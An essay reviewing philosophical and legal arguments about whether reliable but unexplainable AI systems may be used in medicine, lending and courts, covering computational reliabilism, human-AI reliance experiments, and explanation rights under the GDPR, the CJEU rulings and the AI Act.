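A mathematician can safely build on a theorem whose only proof is a long computer check, even if nobody can say why the theorem is true. Several philosophers think doctors and lenders may rely on neural networks in much the same way. They accept that explanations can be useful, but think people may use a network that can't be explained if it is right often enough.

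### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. They had good reason to prescribe both, because patients got better. Doctors have also sometimes acted on plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

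London concludes that we should judge a network the way we judge a drug, by testing whether it works. As Buijsman reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), London thinks it is a mistake to put explainability ahead of accuracy where doctors know little about the underlying causes, because patients pay for it with missed diagnoses and needless tests. Suppose a black box detects 950 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable model detects 920. A hospital that picks the readable model misses 30 more cancers per 1,000, and it is hard to see what those 30 patients gain from the explanation. (If the readable model is just as accurate, as Rudin says it often is for tables of data, the argument doesn't apply.)

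Some critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. The reply has some force, since a more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

### What would the explanation be for?

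Krishnan, whose 2020 paper Buijsman summarises, considers three problems that explanations might solve and argues that people can solve these problems in other ways.

Krishnan addresses three questions. The first is how a person can be justified in believing an output, and she answers that the system's reliability is enough. The second is how to prevent discrimination. She answers that an auditor can find bias in the distribution of outcomes, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that don't require an explainable model. The third is what a person should do when their own judgement conflicts with the network's. She suggests that it may be enough to know which features the network considered.

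Her answer about discrimination is largely right, since an auditor can test for racial bias by changing the race on each application, without looking inside the network. But outcome data have gaps, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it has given them a loan. If it refused nearly everyone from one district, it would have few records that could show the refusals were mistaken.

### Reliability without transparency

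Krishnan's first answer is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice is guessing. Yet the expert can't say exactly how he recognises the bird. Smart and colleagues think that a well-trained bird-recognition network can justify a belief in the same way, and that most people who rely on machine learning are reliabilists without realising it.

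Juan Durán has developed the most detailed version, which he calls computational reliabilism. He applied it to medicine with Karin Jongsma in 2021. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, says that a person is justified in believing an output if, and only if, a reliable system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or at least scientifically sound, most of the time. We recognise such a system by reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types:

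- **technical performance**, such as how the developers collected the data, chose the design, tested the system and dealt with errors;
- **scientific practice**, meaning how well the system and its developers draw on accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge;
- **social scrutiny**, such as whether other researchers have debated the outputs and tried to replicate them.

High accuracy is therefore not enough, as Durán shows with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán says the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but that isn't quite what an AUC measures.) When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which suggested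 that the original network had found some real pattern in the photos.

Durán still denies that this network's output of "criminal" justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with what researchers know about either. This verdict seems right, and it shows that Durán doesn't simply trust a high score.

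His main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched for existing drugs to treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, which doctors use for rheumatoid arthritis. He compares it with an imaginary counterpart that arrives at the same drug by pure data analysis. He argues that BenevolentAI's output is better justified because its designers built in a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The proposal then came under social scrutiny. Other researchers pointed out that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, and BenevolentAI's users accepted limits on when to rely on the proposal.

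But to count the graph in BenevolentAI's favor, somebody has to know that the program contains the graph and uses it. Computational reliabilism was supposed to make such knowledge of a program's inner workings unnecessary. Nobody builds medical concepts into an ordinary trained network, so finding out whether it has learned any requires interpretability research. Durán can reply that clinical trials and comparison with what is known about the disease could still justify the twin's proposal from outside. He says as much, but then most of the justification comes from the trials.

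Grote complained in 2023 that computational reliabilism was too vague for a hospital to work out which tests a network must pass or how accurate it has to be. Under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a system could count as reliable even if it was only slightly better than a bad predecessor. The 2026 version of the theory organises the indicators of reliability better, but Durán admits that he can't fully say how to weigh them or what to do when they conflict.

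### How does anyone know that it is reliable for a new case?

Suppose a neural network that assesses loan applicants was right about 950 of 1,000 past applicants. It was right about 936 of the 960 who owed €30,000 or less (97.5%), but only 14 of the 40 who owed more (35%). Is the lender justified in believing its output about an applicant who owes €35,000? The network is very reliable for applicants in general, but worse than a coin toss for those who owe more than €30,000.

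The same output belongs to many groups of cases, and the system may be reliable for some and unreliable for others. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Using the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because narrower groups contain fewer past cases, and a group that contains only the current case has no record. Grote similarly warns that good overall performance may not settle whether a network is reliable in an individual case, just as the average effect of a drug doesn't determine the best treatment for one patient.

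A system's reliability is even harder to judge on new kinds of cases. The two loan networks described earlier were trained the same way but disagreed about the applicant with €35,000 of debt, because nobody in the records owed more than €30,000. They have the same developers, design, data and test results, so most of Durán's indicators would be the same for both.

Durán defines reliability as a system's tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. The two networks can therefore differ in reliability, even though their records don't show which is better. The lender could find out by inventing applicants with large debts, running both networks on them and asking an experienced loan officer which decisions make sense. This is a good answer for the reliabilist because it doesn't require looking at the weights. But it works because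 debt is an obvious thing to vary. With an X-ray, nobody can list in advance everything that might differ at the next hospital.

London's comparison with drugs is also weakest here. He would test networks in randomised trials. Grote points out that doctors often expect a drug trial's results to hold elsewhere if all the relevant groups of patients took part, whereas a network's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. During training, one network for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists, but at a hospital in Thailand many photos couldn't be graded because of poor lighting. Durán likewise accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had been a success in the United States, though many claims about it turned out to be exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its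 outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

Smart and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether a model still fits the population it serves. Reliabilists can agree, but such checks mostly reveal a problem after the errors have begun. Explanations don't fully solve this either. A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on an obvious shortcut, but as Grote notes, it can't show that a hospital's patients have changed since the network was trained.

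### Believing an output and acting on it

Suppose a screening network flags 100 people, five of whom have cancer. We shouldn't believe that any particular person it flagged has cancer, but it may well be right to send all 100 for a further test. So we can be justified in using a system whose individual outputs we don't believe.

Smart and colleagues think reliabilism leaves out the reverse case, in which a belief is justified but acting on it isn't. A judge may have good grounds for believing a program's output that a prisoner is likely to be arrested again, but on their view this doesn't yet justify keeping him in prison longer. A decision with such consequences has to be open to challenge, and somebody has to answer for it. Even if the program is reliable, the prisoner can't tell it about extenuating circumstances that it has no input for.

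Smart and colleagues think many calls for explainability are misplaced because the people making them treat a moral problem as one about knowledge. They propose human procedures for contesting the program's output, and don't conclude that the program itself must be explainable. This leaves open whether someone can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, a question that also matters to arguments from autonomy and legitimacy.

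Buijsman first tries to do without such arguments. He reads London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma as holding that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right outcome often enough, though none of them puts it quite that way. He then argues that, even by this standard, we should measure how often a person decides correctly with the network's advice, rather than the accuracy of the network alone, because in high-stakes settings the network usually advises a person who makes the decision.

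### When the adviser is better than the person

People can reject good advice from an AI system. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They made a decision, saw the output of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned extra money for correct answers. Participants were 55.5% accurate without the AI and 53.9% accurate with it. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

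That can't be the whole explanation. For yes-or-no questions, if people switch equally often whether the adviser is right or wrong,

joint accuracy = own accuracy + s × (adviser's accuracy − own accuracy)

where s is the share of disagreements in which they switch. With s at 28%, joint accuracy should have been 55.5 + 0.28 × 30.5, or about 64%. To end up at 53.9%, participants would have had to abandon correct answers far more readily than wrong ones. It seems more likely that the adviser was right less than 86% of the time on the reviews they saw. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that an excellent adviser can make no difference. But even by the formula, people who switch so rarely get only 28% of the improvement that is available to them.

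They also respond only weakly to information about accuracy. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2019), also described by Buijsman, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to stop thinking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI adviser, a good one, a worse one or none, and the recruiters knew which kind they had. According to Buijsman, the good adviser was 85% accurate and the worse one 75%. The recruiters had to pick candidates for their mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could score the choices objectively because he had the candidates' test results from an OECD dataset.

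The recruiters with the better adviser were less accurate than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows why this might happen. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application carefully always leads to the correct decision but takes effort that subtracts 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If her adviser is 75% accurate, following it blindly is worth only 0.75, so she checks and is always right. If the adviser is 85% accurate, following it blindly is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and is right 85% of the time. Improving the adviser by 10 points has therefore lowered their joint accuracy by 15 points. If the adviser keeps improving, joint accuracy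 rises again and reaches 100% when the adviser is perfect. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real recruiters can be wrong even after careful checking, but the same tension between the adviser's accuracy and the recruiter's effort remains.

Depending on an adviser is especially harmful when the adviser is bad at some tasks. Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4. Those who used it did 40% better on product ideas than those who didn't, but 23% worse on a business problem where GPT-4 missed important context. A short training in how to use it made their answers to that problem even worse. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these figures are out of date, but people are still prone to trust any adviser that is good at most things, even where it is wrong.

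### Why not remove the person?

Someone who cares only about outcomes could instead conclude from these experiments that, if people spoil good advice, perhaps the machine should decide alone. The case for this looks strong with hotel reviews. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that people get at most 62% right on their own, against about 87% for a simple linear model.

The hotel-review task is unusual, though, because people do hardly better than chance at it. Doctors do much better than chance at diagnosis, and they may be the only ones who notice when a patient is of a kind the network can't handle. After reviewing the arguments in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against letting black boxes act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. People can also stay involved without editing the machine's answers. The central claim of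 *Beyond AI advice* (2026) is that combining independent human and AI judgements gives better accuracy than giving people AI advice.

London has a better defence than removing the doctor. Grote credits him with insisting that we evaluate medical AI by what happens to patients, not just by its accuracy in development. If doctors use the network during a trial and the researchers count how many patients recover, they measure how well the doctors and the network do together. Buijsman's objection therefore defeats the claim that accuracy is all that matters, but not the proposal to test networks like drugs. Such a trial might show that the doctors and the network do badly together, but it wouldn't show how to improve their results. Explanations might help with that.

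### Do explanations improve the decisions?

The usual kinds of explanation have mostly not helped users much. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2023 in which participants saw feature-importance scores or counterfactuals alongside the AI's output. Their reliance on the system and their performance improved little or not at all. This counts against Krishnan's suggestion that a list of the features a network used would be enough to settle a disagreement with it.

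As we saw with counterfactuals, such explanations may not help people predict a system. Buijsman infers that they failed to help people understand the system, so the studies are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve. This is a fair reading, but if every explanation that doesn't help is dismissed as not a proper explanation, no experiment could count against explainability. To avoid this, researchers would have to find explanations that do help people predict a system, and then test whether those people also make better decisions with it.

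Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. Explanations in ordinary language can increase it without making people better at catching incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding such explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain must therefore have come from following correct advice more often.

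An explanation can increase appropriate reliance just by being persuasive. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Appropriate reliance then rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. With an adviser that is right half the time, the gain would be zero. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, and so did inconsistencies in the explanations.

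In at least one comparison, a plain statement of reliability helped people more than an explanation did. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. Participants who were told the model's accuracy performed better than those who saw heatmaps, because they could better tell when the model was likely to beat their own judgement. Krishnan and Durán could reasonably cite this as support.

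### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

The clearest successes come from explanations designed to help people check the AI's answer on a specific task. Buijsman cites two examples, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), the second of which used deliberately partial explanations. People relied less on wrong answers, and overall performance improved. According to *Dissenting Explanations*, the tasks that Vasconcelos and colleagues used let a person verify the answer once they have the explanation.

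An explanation can make an output easier to check. If a program outputs "8,633 is not a prime number", most people can only decide whether to trust it. If it adds "because 89 × 97 = 8,633", they can check the answer in a minute. In the simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, if such an explanation reduces the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.1, checking is worth 0.9 to the recruiter, more than the 0.85 she gets by following the good adviser blindly. She starts checking again, and the joint result returns to 100%. By contrast, highlighting the words "luxury" and "Chicago" in a hotel review doesn't make it easier to find out whether the reviewer ever stayed there.

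These results support Buijsman's claim that explanations can improve outcomes, but only for explanations of the *answer*. The multiplication shows that 8,633 isn't prime, but not how the program found out, and it would be just as useful if the program had looked the answer up in a table. A faithful account of the program's calculation might not help anyone check the answer. So someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want checkable answers, but not necessarily an explainable network. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a black box can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That may be so, but on this evidence it would depend on whether the explanations help clinicians notice wrong diagnoses.

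Explanations can also reduce the harm when a system becomes less accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, which Buijsman describes, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it began making more mistakes. Explanations seem to have protected people here by reducing their reliance on the chatbot, whereas in the language-model experiment above they increased reliance. An explanation that readers work through may have a different effect from one that merely reassures them, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

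Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is about repairing a system over time, where it does matter how the network works. Developers can diagnose some faults from the outputs alone. When Tesla's software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light, the shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler faults are harder to trace, and an explanation of the network might help developers target their repairs. Buijsman concedes that this is partly wishful thinking at present, because developers can do little except retrain the network, and changing its internal parts often has unintended effects.

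Sometimes a person can't check a network's output in time, even with an explanation. Grote mentions a network that uses a patient's health records to predict whether their kidneys will be injured within 48 hours. The prediction draws on so many measurements that doctors can't make a comparable estimate. An explanation could help a doctor find a mistyped blood test, but she can't verify an injury that hasn't happened yet. If she has to decide today whether to treat the patient, her best evidence about the prediction is how often the network has been right about similar patients, preferably at her own hospital.

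## What explanation is owed to the person an output affects?

A network's good record may entitle a doctor or a lender to act on its output, but the patient or the applicant may still have a claim to know why, even if the decision was correct. If the refused applicant, with his income of €40,000 and debts of €35,000, would in fact have defaulted, the lender was right to turn him down but may still owe him an explanation.

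### Reasons to explain a correct decision

Buijsman collects several arguments that it does, none of which relies on explanations making decisions more accurate.

Kate Vredenburgh appeals to a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to look after their own interests when they deal with an institution. They do this by working out how its rules apply to them and planning accordingly, and by holding it to account for past mistakes or unfairness. If the applicant knows that his debts made the difference, he can pay off €5,000 and apply again. He can also check whether the lender has the right figure.

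Bram Vaassen argues that autonomy requires explanations, because people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. This seems to call for information long before anyone makes a decision. A student considering a loan for a degree, for example, would like to know now how the debt will count against her in ten years. Autonomy also calls for some stability in how decisions are made. If the lender retrains its network every month, the applicant may pay off his €5,000 and find that the limit has moved to €25,000, so the explanation he received, though true, would be of no use to him.

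Seth Lazar argues that those who run AI systems gain power over other people, and that in a democracy they need proper authority for it and have to exercise it by legitimate procedures. Using the system for the common good doesn't meet that requirement, just as ruling kindly doesn't make a dictator legitimate. If legitimacy is the aim, explaining each loan refusal privately to the applicant isn't enough. Other citizens also need to be able to judge whether lenders should be making decisions this way.

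So the arguments support different explanations. The applicant needs his own case explained so that he can advocate for himself, the student needs to know the general rule in advance, and the public needs to know what the system is for and who is accountable for it.

### Doubts about a right

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in "No Right to an Explanation" that people have no right to an explanation of most decisions, and no right to most kinds of explanation.

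A sceptic can point out that some explanations don't help the people who receive them. If the lender's figures are correct and the applicant can't reduce his debts, he can't act on the reason for his refusal. Explanations can also harm other people. If the lender has to use a less accurate model to be able to explain it, some applicants who would have repaid will be refused. And an independent reviewer with full access to the network may catch more mistakes than applicants could.

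The first of these points is weak, because nobody can tell in advance whose explanation will turn out to be useful. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He couldn't change either fact, but he had learned that the decision was worth contesting. The points about cost and independent review are stronger. They support limiting the right where explanations are expensive, and they show that people need other protections as well.

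Michele Loi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that organisations disclose a system's goals and how well it meets them, instead of its inner workings. A lender would publish what it trained the network to predict, how accurate the predictions are, what biases it has found, and how well its complaints procedures work. Someone could then object, without inspecting the network itself, that it should predict whether people eventually repay rather than whether they miss a single payment.

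Buijsman thinks such disclosure lets people challenge the system but not an individual decision. That seems right, since an applicant who learns that the network is 95% accurate can't tell whether its decision about him was a mistake.

Henin and Le Métayer suggest that a person could also contest the reasoning by proposing a different rule and testing it against the system's. Buijsman objects that we don't know where an opaque network's boundary between approval and refusal lies, so it would be hard to say what the new rule changes. This objection is only partly right, because the lender could run both rules on past applications and list the cases where they differ. But somebody would still have to argue that the new rule treats those cases better, and knowing why the network treats them as it does would help.

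### Keeping the network out of the refusal

Buijsman proposes that we should be able to explain the *decision*, and that an opaque network can contribute to a decision without being part of its explanation. He wants to avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision, with a person there to check it.

One of his examples is a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Many such systems output a patient's risk of sepsis, which a doctor must accept or reject. The system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2024 instead suggests possible diagnoses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it to the patient without mentioning the network.

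In another example, which Buijsman takes from Zerilli and colleagues, a health insurer's system scores every claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without help from the system and approves many of them. Everyone whose claim fails can therefore talk to a person who knows why. Nobody needs to contest a payment, so Buijsman thinks the system's reliability is enough to justify the automatic approvals, which the insurer also checks regularly.

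This is a practical proposal, and the refused applicant would be better off under it. A loan officer would have decided his case and could give her reasons. (They might not be her real reasons, as the experiment with the stockings suggests, but he could argue with them.)

Some questions people may ask still lead back to the network, however. Suppose two people make similar claims for a treatment that their policies exclude. One claim scores just above the threshold, and the insurer pays it unread. The other scores just below, and an employee notices the exclusion and rejects it. The employee can explain why she rejected that claim. But if the claimant asks why the insurer paid the other claim and not hers, the answer is the difference in their scores, which nobody can explain. In the sepsis example, a patient whose doctor missed the disease may ask why nobody ordered the right test. Buijsman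 assumes that doctors will remain good at choosing tests. If they don't, that question also leads back to the network.

The insurer's procedure also works best when there is enough for everyone. If a company has 60 interview places and a network automatically fills 50, a person may read the remaining applications carefully, but most of those applicants lost their chance when the network filled the places.

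### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in Articles 15 and 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with their explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human involved, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. The recital is part of the preamble and not binding in itself, so it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

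The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since ruled on two cases about credit scores. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

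If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her the information, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The ruling is also a warning for designs like Buijsman's, because a company can't escape Article 22 just by having someone else make the final decision if that decision nearly always follows the score.

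In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what explanation people are entitled to. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

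The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result, mainly because they can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result, may be enough.

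The full derivation that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation of the mammogram network would therefore fail in court. The lender could probably comply by telling the loan applicant the network's short rule for how much income each amount of debt requires. The law, like the pragmatists, requires an explanation to suit the person who receives it. The words "actually applied" seem to require that it also be true of the system, so a readable surrogate that gets this applicant's case wrong shouldn't qualify.

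In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) is much less optimistic, arguing that the ruling gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Companies write the explanations themselves and have an interest in avoiding accountability, while the technical information that could expose a false explanation is excluded. If a company claims that its explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court has to weigh the interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). Metikoš expects companies to use this step to delay.

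Taken literally, his first claim is too strong, because an account of a procedure that the agency didn't apply wouldn't meet the Court's standard. The Court's statement that a formula alone is insufficient also doesn't prevent anyone from providing one as well. But he is right about the practical problem. CK could tell something was wrong only because the score she received contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a false explanation that fits the decision doesn't have a contradiction like that to notice.

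### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right, which also covers decisions made by people with the help of AI. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

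An applicant could use Article 86 where a loan officer had considered the network's score along with other information and made her own decision. It is less certain what he would learn. The lender could describe the system's role by saying "The score counted for more than your employer's reference" without knowing how the network arrived at the score. As of August 2025, the CJEU had not yet interpreted the article. Metikoš hopes the court will take it to require inherently interpretable models in such cases, though the wording doesn't obviously support that.

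Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

### The Dutch draft and the Uber fine

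In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the explanations that the GDPR requires. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds. Organisations must offer everyone a general explanation of what data they may use and how much each factor counts overall, usually before the decision. On request, they must also give a specific explanation with the person's own data, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores. These explanations partly meet both the student's need and the applicant's.

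PPC Land reports that the draft discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, but cites a study that found none of the available techniques explains a decision completely enough. No technique seems sufficient for the most opaque models, and an organisation has to work out *before* using such a model whether it will be able to explain the decisions. It also can't rely on asking a language model to explain itself, because the reply would describe the answer and not the system, as with the sum of 36 and 59.

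In a less convincing example, the draft recommends telling a refused applicant that the amount he asked for had the most significant impact on the decision. He will understand that, but he won't learn how much less he should have asked for or whether his income also mattered. The draft may change, since the authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

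In August 2026, the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case began with a complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human involvement. Drivers can't earn anything on the platform while their accounts are blocked.

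Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes, so a court may reduce or cancel the fine.

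If the authority is right about the facts, the case shows how little an explanation can do alone. "We close accounts with low ratings" is a clear reason, but giving it would not have made Uber's automatic decision lawful. Uber's systems also treated an unnecessary detour as a sign of fraud. A driver who knew this could reply that the road had been closed, but someone at Uber would have to consider that reply. The authority also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*, drivers didn't know that machines had made the decisions, which kept them from contesting the outcome.

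### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA now discloses much of what it had refused to tell OQ. On 17 March 2026, as Mondaq reports, it replaced a score based on about 250 data attributes with one based on 12 criteria, including payment history, the number of credit cards and the age of the oldest one. People receive points for each criterion, up to a total of 999, and can recalculate their own score.

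Someone with no missed payments on record gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. (SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is unsettled.) So a default settled today lowers the score by 164 points now and will still lower it by 112 in two years. A person can use these figures to decide whether to wait before applying for a mortgage, without running a program to search for counterfactuals.

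The reform also lets consumers see the same score as lenders. Since 2008, SCHUFA had given consumers a general score that differed from the industry-specific scores lenders used, so even a perfect explanation of it would not have explained the score a lender saw.

A transparent score can still be unfair. One of the 12 criteria is the consumer's age, which nobody can change, and telling consumers that age affects their score doesn't justify using it. Applicants also can't tell from the points what cutoff a particular bank uses.

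We can't tell from the number of criteria whether the new score predicts defaults as well as the old one. Rudin would expect little or no loss of accuracy, since she thinks simple models do well on this kind of data. To find out, we would have to score the same people under both systems and compare how well each separated those who later defaulted from those who didn't. If the simpler score were less accurate, the sceptics' point about lost accuracy would apply.

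### Who gains if fewer people appeal?

The CJEU wants people to have explanations so that they can contest decisions. In a study of 859 UK adults, explanations made people less inclined to do so. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, says that participants imagined losing a court case that had been decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales:

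| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust largely because participants felt the court was treating them with respect. That can be a real benefit. Philosophers such as Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie think that a fair procedure has to let people be heard even when the right result doesn't depend on it. A court that explains itself may also deserve more trust than one that doesn't. And someone who has lost a case fairly is better off if the explanation keeps them from pursuing a hopeless appeal.

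But a general description of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, even though such a description contains no information about whether the AI made a mistake in this case. This suggests that most of the effect didn't come from people learning that their own ruling was sound. Participants also only imagined a ruling, so the results may not carry over to people who have lost a real case.

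Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 50% to 40% in both groups. The courts then hear 100 fewer appeals. Ninety of the people dissuaded from appealing had lost rightly and save themselves the trouble of an appeal, but the other ten had lost wrongly and will never have the mistake corrected. An explanation that served the losing parties would make appeals less common among the 900 and more common among the 100. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants a ruling with an error that the explanation reveals.

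Metikoš uses the term "procedural sedative" for an explanation that calms people without helping them contest anything. The study shows why courts or companies might want to use explanations this way, but not that they do. They save money whenever someone doesn't appeal, whether or not the decision was right.
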